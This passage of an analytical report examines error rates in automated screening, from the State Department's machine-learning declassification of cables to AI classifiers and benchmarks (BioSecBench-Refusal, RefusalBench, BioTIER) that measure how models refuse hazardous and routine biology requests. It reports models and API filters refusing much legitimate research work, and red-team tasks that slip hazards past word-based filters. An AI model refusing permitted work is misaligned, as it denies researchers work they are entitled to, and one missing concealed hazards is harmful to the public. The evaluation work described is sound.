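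Reviewers agreed with the model much less often on exempted cables. They upheld only 58.1% of the 405 exemptions they checked and wanted to release the other 170 or so cables. Stehle and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, and report that going over the policy with them solved the problem. This is plausible, because reviewers largely agreed with the model's clearances in the same round. But the model had also changed since the earlier check, and the poster gives no corrected figure that would rule out that change as the cause.

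If State's explanation is right, it also casts doubt on the 99.5% figure. A reviewer who overrules an exemption wants to release the cable, so the misreading must have made reviewers too willing to release. They would also have been too willing to approve the model's clearances. If they checked the 2,037 cleared cables before anyone corrected their misreading, they agreed with the model on some of them because both made the same mistake.

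By the end, reviewers decided about 20% of the 1998 cables themselves, including every exemption, and accepted the model's decisions on the other 80%. State declassified 98% of the cables and exempted 2%.

### Sorting out the public claims

State has given several figures for the model's accuracy. Its annual freedom of information report for 2023 put agreement with human reviewers at 97% to 99%. In September its chief data scientist, Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, told the advisory committee that agreement was "around 96%", a figure that Government Executive (2023) repeated. In October Federal News Network reported Stein's claim that the model was 97% as accurate as humans and that some of the remaining 3% came from faulty data. In November the department's chief data and AI officer, Graviss (2023), told the Senate that the model had been "over 97 percent accurate" in testing. The poster from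 2024 gives 99%, plus or minus one point.

The 99% at the top of the first range matches the 98.97% from the 1997 test. The poster's 99% is a separate estimate for the 1998 cables. The source of the other figures is less clear, because the only published test result near 96% or 97% is the 96.53% baseline, the score for declassifying everything. Someone may have read the wrong line, or the 97% may have come from another version of the model, such as one that had to decide every cable.

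Being "97% as accurate as humans" is also different from agreeing with them 97% of the time. To support the accuracy claim, State would have needed an independent set of correct answers to score both the model and the reviewers. It had only the reviewers' own decisions, and the reviewers would have scored 100% against those by definition.

*Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*, a promotional article by the Partnership for Public Service, wrongly credits the project's pilots with having declassified more than 78,000 cables using machine learning. The Partnership is the non-profit whose course led Stein to start the project. The figure is about the size of the 1997 test set, but people had already reviewed every cable in that set, and the model had made no decision on more than a third of them.

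Other departments report their results even more simply. The Department of Health and Human Services' *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, which describes an AI system that proposes redactions, gives a single error rate of under 5%, without separating misses from false alarms. Releasing all of State's cables without review would also produce an error rate under 5%, because fewer than 5% of them need to stay classified.

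### How many exempt cables the model may have missed

None of these figures measures the share of exempt cables that the process caught. The estimate below for 1998 is calculated from State's rounded percentages, and State has not published it.

State exempted about 2% of 121,536 cables, or roughly 2,430. It cleared about 80%, or roughly 97,200, on the model's word. Suppose that the 99% accuracy applies to these cleared cables, that every error among them is a cable that should have been exempt, and that reviewers made no mistakes on the rest. Then the misses come to 1% of 97,200, or about 970, and:

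recall = exempt cables caught / all exempt cables = 2,430 / (2,430 + 970) = 71%

On these assumptions, a process that is 99% accurate releases more than a quarter of the cables it is meant to withhold. State's margin of one point either way means the number of misses could range from none at 100% accuracy to about 1,940 at 98%, where recall drops to 56%. Clearing every cable unread would also score about 98%, or 97% if the 970 misses count as exempt, so the bottom of State's range is no more accurate than having no review.

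The quality checks offer a way to narrow this down.

| Share of cleared cables that are wrong | Where the rate comes from | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Top of State's range | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | Check before retraining | about 100 | 96% |
| 0.5% | Check after retraining | about 490 | 83% |
| 1% | Middle of State's range | about 970 | 71% |
| 2% | Bottom of State's range | about 1,940 | 56% |

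The 0.5% estimate is probably the best of these because it comes from the retrained model. But it is based on only about ten objections, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would put recall between just over 70% and just over 90%. If the reviewers were too willing to release cables, recall is towards the lower end of that range or below it.

State could roughly halve the uncertainty in its estimate by drawing a random sample five times as large. Reviewers would have to read about 8,000 more cables, which is a small part of the reading that the model saved them.

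### Mixed cables and other agencies' secrets

The model gives each cable a single score and either clears or exempts the whole thing, so a decision that State counts as correct can still be wrong for part of a cable. Stehle and colleagues say that redaction is rarely necessary, because cables seldom contain personal correspondence. But a cable built like the Marigold memo would have a harmless paragraph about sea temperature and a sensitive one about a foreign harbour. Exempting the cable would withhold the harmless paragraph, and clearing it would release the sensitive one. A reviewer would black out the sensitive paragraph and release the other. Stein told the committee that the technology could redact names, email accounts and some other private details fairly well, but not anything that required judgement.

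Long cables with one sensitive sentence are probably among the hardest for the model to classify, since nearly all their words are harmless. Misclassifying one counts as a single error in the published figures, the same as misclassifying a cable that is secret throughout.

Secrets that belong to other agencies raise a separate problem. State declassified 98% of the 1998 cables because they contained no secrets that State itself wanted to protect. If a cable may also contain intelligence or military information, State has to refer it to the agency concerned. Charlston wrote that such information confused the model, and that reviewers had long used keyword searches to find it. Stein said that the model had not been very good at recognising material that needed referral, because it had so few examples to learn from. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (June 2024) still listed referrals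 as something the team was working to improve.

If a cable quoted the working depth of the Marigold buoy, the model could clear it and State could count that as a correct decision, even though the Navy would object. The recall figures above therefore cover only State's own secrets. Keyword searches and referrals presumably catch many of other agencies' secrets, but State has published no figures on this.

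### Drift, and what the tests can predict

A model trained on one year's cables gradually fits later ones less well, which engineers call drift. This happens partly because the subjects change. Cables from 1998 discuss the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa, which no earlier cable could have described. Judgments about what is sensitive also change, even for old events. Stein warned that a country or topic that was safe to write about last year may suddenly not be.

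State's test accounted for changes between years better than most. Souza and colleagues trained and tested their program on cables from the same years. State's team trained its model on cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997, so the model faced a new year, as it would in use. But the team ran the model on the 1997 cables several times while improving it, and chose the thresholds with a 1% test error rate in mind. The 98.97% figure is therefore partly a result of tuning the model to that year. The checks on the 1998 cables are better evidence because the answers for those cables did not yet exist when the team tuned the model.

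Reviewers exempted 3.47% of the cables in the 1997 test but only about 2% of those from 1998. This lower exemption rate may partly explain why agreement on cleared cables rose from 99.3% in the test to 99.9% in the first check.

To deal with drift, the State Department retrains the model each year on new human decisions and has people watch for new topics. In 2024 it was also designing a dashboard to monitor the model. Retraining depends on people seeing the new kinds of secrets, and they may not. If a new subject had produced 50 sensitive cables in 1998 and the retrained model had cleared them all, the sample of 2,037 cleared cables would have had about a 40% chance of including none of them. As reviewers read fewer cables, they also make fewer decisions for the model to learn from.

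Other records are even harder for the model to review than cables, which have standard headers and subject tags. Stein expected it to start breaking down on an email with a few different attachments. By June 2024, the model had reviewed a total of 450,000 cables, and State had begun a trial on memos and similar files.

The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (March 2025) appears to be the latest official account of the programme. It gives no error rates. It records that State used machine learning on the 1999 cables during 2024 and was still exploring whether to extend it to other records. It calls the work a pilot, although officials had described it as fully operational in 2023. State was still posting cables from 1997 online, and people had reviewed all of those, so outside readers couldn't use them to look for mistakes in the clearances that nobody had checked.

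Outsiders have also had fewer chances to ask about the model. State had briefed its historical advisory committee, made up largely of academics, on it. The Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024), the minutes of one meeting, records plans to use machine learning to speed up the declassification of the government's official history of its foreign relations. The committee later cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025), a summary of the official notice.

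The second condition was that error rates in tests predict error rates in use. This holds fairly well for cables from neighbouring years that the model clears, since both checks came within a percentage point of what the team expected. For exempted cables, the forecast was once off by 27 percentage points, apparently because the people applying the rules had changed how they interpreted them. Nobody has shown that the condition holds for emails, or for cables about events unlike any in the training set. Cables from 2001, including those about the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, reach their 25-year deadline at the end of 2026, and the results from the 1990s are a weak guide to how many of their secrets the model would miss.

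## Error rates of models that screen hazardous requests

The State Department could test its model on real cables that people had already judged. An AI company has no such archive of questions about nuclear weapons and can't easily build one, because some of the knowledge needed to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones is secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, to build a model that screens conversations about nuclear topics. Their collaboration is the closest link so far between the government's secrecy system and the models AI companies use to screen hazardous requests.

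### Warning signs drawn from secret knowledge

The partnership began in April 2024. For about a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not disclose what this testing found.

The NNSA's experts know which facts would help somebody build a bomb, but a list of those facts would itself be secret. So they wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency developed the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. The list isn't public, but the principle is that a question can be a warning sign even to somebody who doesn't know the answer.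 For example, the Navy could have asked a contractor to report anyone who kept asking how deep the Marigold buoy could go, without telling the contractor the depth.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels were known. The NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' chats, so the company generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from the agency's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that it generated more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores agreed with the labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

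These labels are more authoritative than most because people who know the secret facts approved them. But the training and the test were both based on the same list, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). If the NNSA left some route to a weapon off the list, the classifier would not have learned to spot it, and the test would not have revealed the gap. Repeated tuning may also have inflated the final score, as it may have for the State Department's 1997 cables, unless the last round used fresh prompts.

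Keeping the list current depends on Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA, which came into doubt in early 2026 when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. Without the NNSA, Anthropic would have no obvious way to check new labels against classified information.

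### What the test results imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the test, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. State's model caught only 68% of the exempt cables it classified, but many exempt cables are less clear-cut than Anthropic's artificial prompts, which the company says were clear examples.

The three figures also reveal the mix of prompts in the test, which Anthropic didn't publish. Every error was a miss, so the overall error rate (3.8%) must equal the share of harmful prompts multiplied by the miss rate (5.2%):

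share harmful = 3.8% / 5.2% = 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Flagging every prompt would have been correct 73% of the time.

The claim of no false alarms therefore rests on only about 80 harmless prompts. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3/81, or about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 27 would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

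Even that limit assumes that the harmless prompts resemble what real users write. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for plans to edit genomes. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts the upper limit on its rate of wrongful refusals near 1%. But 280 of those plans differed only in the name of the gene, so the paper applies the limit only to that set of plans and not to research in general. A set of 80 varied prompts may well be better evidence of how often a screen refuses legitimate requests.

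The mix of prompts matters even more. Nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's test prompts were harmful, whereas almost everybody who asks Claude about nuclear physics is presumably a student, a journalist or curious. Nobody has published the share of real nuclear conversations that are harmful. Suppose that it is one in 10,000, and that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones, a rate consistent with the test results. Out of a million nuclear conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the classifier would flag about 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

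precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than 1% of the classifier's flags are correct, although its precision would be over 99% with the test's own mix of prompts. The next table shows the precision under other assumptions, with recall fixed at 94.8%.

| Harmful share of conversations | 3.7% of harmless ones flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 49% | 91% |
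| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 9% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does a similar calculation for systems that detect impostors, and recommends publishing a range like this because the true prevalence of attacks is rarely known. As a partial remedy, it suggests running the check only where the stakes are high, since attacks make up a larger share of cases there.

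If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier would need a false alarm rate below about 0.01% for half of its flags to be right. By the rule of three, showing this would take testing it on about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. A few hundred artificial prompts are too few for this test, but a company with millions of users has enough conversations.

### The classifier on real conversations

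Anthropic has run the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. It reports that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing those events. This resembles the drift that worried the State Department's data scientists, but it happened much faster. The department reviews cables when they are 25 years old, so it has far longer to prepare for a new subject than the few hours that may be available for a model that screens requests.

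A second stage, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected the mistakes. It looks at many flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified these as harmless talk about current events. A second stage like this can greatly improve precision when the first classifier's is very poor. In the example above, if it dismissed 99 out of every 100 false alarms and kept all the real ones, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 49%. Anthropic hasn't said how often either stage is wrong on real traffic.

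The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch hazardous requests that the first stage misses. State's human checks largely share this bias. The second stage also takes time, which isn't a big problem for a system that monitors conversations for signs of misuse. But a filter that has to decide before the model answers would already have turned away the person asking about the news.

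There is less evidence about misses. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts, and the classifier caught them. Blind testing is a good method, but Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any, and a deliberately alarming prompt is probably easier to catch than a careful one.

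Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks Anthropic's nuclear classifier is misconceived. According to the institute's summary of *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater".

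The best reply is that a bomb-maker needs more than secret information. A lot of relevant physics and engineering is public, and a capable model could help someone find it, combine it and work out why an attempt had failed. The rules on Restricted Data already account for this, since they can cover private work. The classifier also identifies people who are trying to build a weapon, which is useful even if Claude couldn't help them.

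This answers the claim that the classifier has nothing to protect, but it doesn't show that the classifier prevents much harm. That depends on how much more an unscreened Claude would help someone than a good library would. The NNSA's year of red-teaming presumably produced the best evidence on this question, but that evidence remains undisclosed. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason not to read 94.8% as the share of nuclear danger that Anthropic has removed.

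### Three tests in biology

Outsiders have tested refusals in biology much more thoroughly. In 2026, three groups published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. The benchmarks all include both harmless and risky requests, so they measure false alarms as well as misses.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using files and software. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, each based on published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. In one red-team task, the user requests help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and the protein can be recognised as a toxin only by examining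 that sequence. The researchers ran every task three times in each of 16 configurations, which each paired a model with the software that runs it as an agent.

The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so configurations that refused more red-team tasks generally refused more routine ones too. Wintermute and colleagues think that most refusals were a reaction to surface wording. The routine tasks contained many terms like "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the writers of the red-team tasks had avoided obvious warning words.

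These results are less damning than they look. The hazards in the red-team tasks are deliberately hidden, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that a model would help with an openly dangerous request. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them. The researchers have a stake in the matter too, since most of them work at two companies that use AI for biology. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio's summary of the work, one of them says of using leading models for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

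In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of each task almost fixed and changed only its subject. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the version labelled dual-use (usable for good or bad ends). They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models, and three other AI models judged whether each response was a refusal. Refusal rates over all the prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

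Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that asked openly for harmful help, with no medical or defensive purpose. Seven models refused these every time. Three others (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) each refused only once in 75 attempts, so their low refusal rates on the main test were not a sign of good judgement.

The largest of the three tests comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists and sorted into three tiers according to who should get an answer.

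| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | 249 | No ordinary user |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The study ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models between April and July 2026. For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the top two tiers. Refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts that these two refused were close to dangerous subjects.

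A model can refuse 95% of hazardous requests overall and still answer nearly all requests about one kind of hazard. Sorting the prompts by theme exposed this kind of gap. One catastrophe-tier theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on the hazardous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

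The models in these tests are no longer the newest, but the problem persists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% on the 398 hazardous prompts for Beam, a newer model. This was the second-highest rate among the 13 models compared.

### Why a refusal rate ranks models badly

A model that refuses everything has perfect recall and is useless. Kimi K2.6 came close to this in RefusalBench. It refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts, which sounds very safe, but it also refused 91.5% of the benign ones. To separate judgement from mere reluctance, Weidener and colleagues used a measure called Youden's J:

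J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

In records review terms, J is recall minus the false alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect screen and 0 for one that refuses at random, whatever its refusal rate. Kimi scored 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, because it refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of the benign ones. It refused less than half of all prompts and ranked seventh by refusal rate.

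A rising refusal rate can also make a model look safer when it has become worse at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt and a third of the benign ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also refused every dual-use prompt but refused 76.6% of the benign ones, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

But J depends on someone correctly deciding which prompts a model should refuse, and the benchmarks disagree about this. Weidener and colleagues put any protein with an official "toxin" label in the dual-use tier and count a refusal as a success. Wintermute and colleagues treat designing proteins that bind cobra toxin as routine work and count a refusal against the model. A model that refused both tasks would raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on the other for much the same decision. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that no independent expert checked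 whether refusals in the borderline and dual-use tiers were justified.

They also calculated J with the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use tier, which changed the ranking a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922, second only to Grok. It recognised openly harmful requests almost every time but usually gave at least some help with research on toxins and dangerous pathogens. Whether that is poor screening or good judgement depends on the policy, and developers' policies differ. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for hacking tasks, avoids this problem by not setting a single correct threshold for refusal.

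Refusal rates also depend on how a refusal is defined. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a partial answer with warnings 64.3% of the time. A simple count treats these answers as compliance, whether the model gave most of a method with a disclaimer or only general background. Nine of the 18 leading models that Weidener and colleagues compared often gave such partial answers, and nobody has yet checked how useful those answers would be to an attacker.

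Several models appear in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, so their scores can be compared directly. The BioTIER figures are from each model's first run.

| Model | Harmless refused, RefusalBench | Harmless refused, BioTIER | Risky refused, RefusalBench | Risky refused, BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less | 87.7% | 67.2% |
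| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2% to 5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less | 17.0% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less | 95.3% | under 30% |

Only Grok scores similarly on both benchmarks. For Opus 4.7, J is 0.23 in RefusalBench and would be 0.74 in BioTIER. Most of the difference in false alarms probably comes from the choice of harmless prompts. RefusalBench's prompts call for working methods in protein design, while BioTIER's harmless prompts are shorter and more conceptual. Refusal rates also varied by task within RefusalBench, where Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme.

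Kimi's results are harder to explain because it was the most cautious model in one test and among the more permissive in the other. The difference could come from the prompts, the grading or the service through which the researchers accessed the model.

### Filters that act before the model reasons

In many of these tests, a separate screening model, or filter, made the decision instead of the model being tested. Companies often place such a filter in the API, the channel through which other software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Wintermute and colleagues could distinguish the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals because a blocked request returns a standard message. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same reason,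 a safety policy, which also suggests a standard filter more than case-by-case judgement.

A filter that reads only the request can't find a hazard in an attached file, just as a keyword search would miss the depth limit in the Marigold memo. The filter may also prevent the model from doing better, because the model can't examine a file once the filter ends the conversation. For the same reason, the 4% figure doesn't show how cautious GPT-5.5 would be on its own. The model declined about 7% of the tasks that reached it, and nobody knows what it would have done with the tasks that didn't.

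Wintermute and colleagues hope that screening will come to rely on reasoning about the biology rather than on words. To test this idea, they ran a second experiment in which the agents judged whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. But in one GPT-5.5 configuration, the model's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20%, compared with 4% when it was asked to do the work. On these numbers, asking a model to assess risk made it more likely to refuse both hazardous and routine tasks. The samples are small because filters had already blocked many of the tasks, and better models may reason more accurately.

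Filters can be selective, however. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again on 2 July, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and an API filter now produced nearly all of them, having produced none before. Its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that, across a wider range of subjects, models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. Gemini's improvement shows that this tendency among existing models is not inevitable. BioTIER's harmless prompts may still be too easy to reveal which harmless requests the new filter wrongly blocks, since GPT-5.5 also looks nearly faultless on them.

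In the same retest, GPT-5.5 fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20 by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes such changes as evidence that developers modify their safeguards while the models are in service. A measured error rate therefore applies to a particular service on a particular date. The same model may behave differently when accessed through another company, or after its developer adjusts a filter without changing the model's name. A filter may also act without producing a visible refusal. When a request triggers the cybersecurity filter for Claude Opus 5.5, the service can pass it to the older Opus 5, and *CyberDualEval* has to count that as a refusal.

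### How well the tests predict errors in use

The second condition for applying lessons from declassification review to hazard screens is that error rates in tests predict error rates in use. This condition holds less well for hazard screens than for State's cables. State at least tested its model on real cables from later years. The hazard tests use prompts that specialists wrote or programs generated, in proportions very different from those of real traffic. For GPT-5.5, two careful teams working within a few months of each other measured false alarm rates of about 58% and at most about 2%. A hospital laboratory could not use either figure to predict how often the model would refuse its requests.

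Developers could estimate a screen's false alarm rate from their own records. When harmful requests are very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of conversations flagged is close to the false alarm rate. In the nuclear example, the classifier flags 1.01% of conversations, and its false alarm rate is 1%. A developer could publish the share flagged without revealing anything about its users or its list of indicators.

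Misses are much harder to measure this way. In the same example, the classifier misses about five harmful conversations in a million, or one for every 190,000 it clears. A sample of about 2,000 cleared items, like the one State checked, would almost certainly contain no misses. Developers instead have to plant test requests in the traffic, as Anthropic's red-teamers did by accident. The result would be most useful if the people writing the requests had never seen the list the classifier learned from.

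## What each error costs and where to set the threshold

A developer who knew a screen's error rates exactly would still have to choose a threshold, and the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### The rule for one threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item is sensitive, *M* the cost of a miss and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the item is a mistake only if it is sensitive, so clearing costs *pM* on average. Withholding it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so withholding costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average. Clearing is cheaper when *pM* < (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to:

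p < A / (A + M)

Suppose that keeping a harmless record closed costs the public $100 and releasing a secret costs $10,000. A record should then stay closed if its chance of being sensitive is above 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. A record with a 2% chance should therefore stay closed, although it is almost certainly harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also counts the costs of correct decisions. In its everyday example, a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold here depends only on the ratio of *M* to *A*, so someone has to judge how many needlessly closed records would be as bad as one leak, but doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a leak.

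### Adding a reviewer

A records office usually has a third choice, which is to pay a person to read the item. Let *R* be the cost of that review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Review beats clearing when *pM* > *R*, and it beats withholding when (1 − *p*)*A* > *R*. It therefore pays when:

R/M < p < 1 − R/A

This range is the ideal unsure band. If reading a record costs $5, the band in the example runs from 0.05% to 95%.

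| Chance that the record is sensitive | Cost of clearing | Cost of withholding | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $2 | $99.98 | $5 | Clear |
| 2% | $200 | $98 | $5 | Review |
| 97% | $9,700 | $3 | $5 | Withhold |

The band is wide because the $5 cost of a review is small compared with the cost of either error. It shrinks as review gets more expensive and disappears at about $99. For an AI model, *R* includes the user's wait. An answer to a chemistry question loses much of its value if it arrives the next day, so the band may disappear even where reviewers are cheap.

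Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns programs that read financial documents, accounts for these mistakes in a similar rule. If an item still has a probability *r* of being wrong after review, the lower limit of the band rises to *R/M* + *r*. With *r* at 1%, the limit in the example rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, so people should read far fewer records.

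That formula assumes that every item carries the same risk after review, which fits secrets poorly, because a reviewer can't leak a secret from a record that has none. If reviewers overlook a fixed share of the sensitive records, the lower limit is *R/M* divided by the share they catch. If they overlook 30%, the limit rises only to about 0.07%, so even mediocre reviewers are worth paying when a miss costs this much.

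### Why a score of 0.10 may not mean 10%

The State Department shows audiences a version of its model in which the unsure band runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If the scores were true probabilities, *R/M* and *R/A* would both be 0.10, so a leaked secret would cost exactly as much as a needlessly closed cable, and each would cost ten times as much as a review. With the 1997 test's band of 0.01 to 0.90, a leaked secret would cost ten times as much as a needlessly closed cable, but only 100 times as much as a review. If reviewing a cable cost $5, leaking a secret would cost $500.

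We can't fairly infer State's values from these numbers, because the 1997 test showed that the scores aren't probabilities. Elkan describes one way scores become too extreme. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple kind of program, treats every word as separate evidence, so it counts "missile", "warhead" and "silo" in a cable as three pieces of evidence even though they all reflect one subject. Such programs tend to rank items in the right order, and Elkan recommends finding the threshold by testing instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

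Scores also mislead when the share of sensitive items changes. Engineers often train a screen on a more even mix than it will meet in use, since it would otherwise see few sensitive examples. Elkan shows how to correct for this, and the correction is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a sensitive item in use / odds in training)

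Suppose that half of the training requests were hazardous and the screen gives a new request a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is hazardous in use, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, so the request has only about a 1% chance of being hazardous. A developer who applied the cost rule to the raw score would therefore block far too many requests. The correction works only if hazardous and harmless requests each look the same in use as they did in training.

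### Sending reviewers to the costliest mistakes

Lawyers have a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents but may hold back privileged ones, such as legal advice. Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, propose having a program decide on every document first, then ranking the documents by the expected cost of a wrong decision, which is the chance of each mistake multiplied by its cost. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the expected cost of a wrong decision on the next document is less than the cost of reading it.

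In their example, reading a document costs $5, and disclosing a privileged one carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement, so a miss costs $2,000 on average. A false alarm costs $5,000. They assume that the other side may challenge the whole review once the lawyers have wrongly withheld 20 documents on top of the 500 that are privileged, and they spread the same $100,000 over those 20 mistakes. Without a reviewer, the lawyers should therefore withhold a document only if the probability that it is privileged is above 5,000 / 7,000, or 71%.

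The best policy changes with the assumptions. Oard and colleagues calculate that lawyers should read everything if $125,000 is at stake and there are 10,000 privileged documents, but nothing if $3,000 is at stake and there are 5,000. To turn scores into probabilities, they suggest having people check a few decisions at high, medium and low confidence, then estimating the error rates between those levels. This is practical for lawsuits but much harder for hazardous requests, because misses are rare.

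*Semi-Automated Text Classification for Sensitivity Identification* (Berardi, Esuli and colleagues) tested this kind of ranking on the 1,111 British records from the first Glasgow experiment. The researchers had no costs in dollars, so they measured errors with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. Ranking the records only by the chance of a mistake, and checking about 5% of them, would cut the error by about 24%. Ranking them by the kind of mistake as well would cut it by about 27%. With 20% of the records checked, the two methods performed almost equally well.

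A ranking based on perfect knowledge of the mistakes would have cut the error by about 57% with the same 5% of the reading. Berardi and colleagues suspect that their weak program produced unreliable confidence scores. If so, a records office in that position would gain more from better probabilities than from carefully debating how serious each kind of error is.

### Who bears the cost

These rules give the best decision for someone who suffers the consequences of both kinds of error, which a reviewer doesn't. If a reviewer releases an informant's name, superiors will want to know who approved it, but a historian who is refused a harmless record can't see what is missing and will usually never learn about the mistake.

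Suppose the reviewer bears the full $10,000 cost of a miss but only $5 of the $100 that a false alarm costs the public. The threshold for clearing a record falls from about 1% to 0.05%. The unsure band disappears because reading a record costs as much as the reviewer would lose by wrongly closing it. A reviewer who followed these incentives would close, without reading, any record with more than a 0.05% chance of being sensitive.

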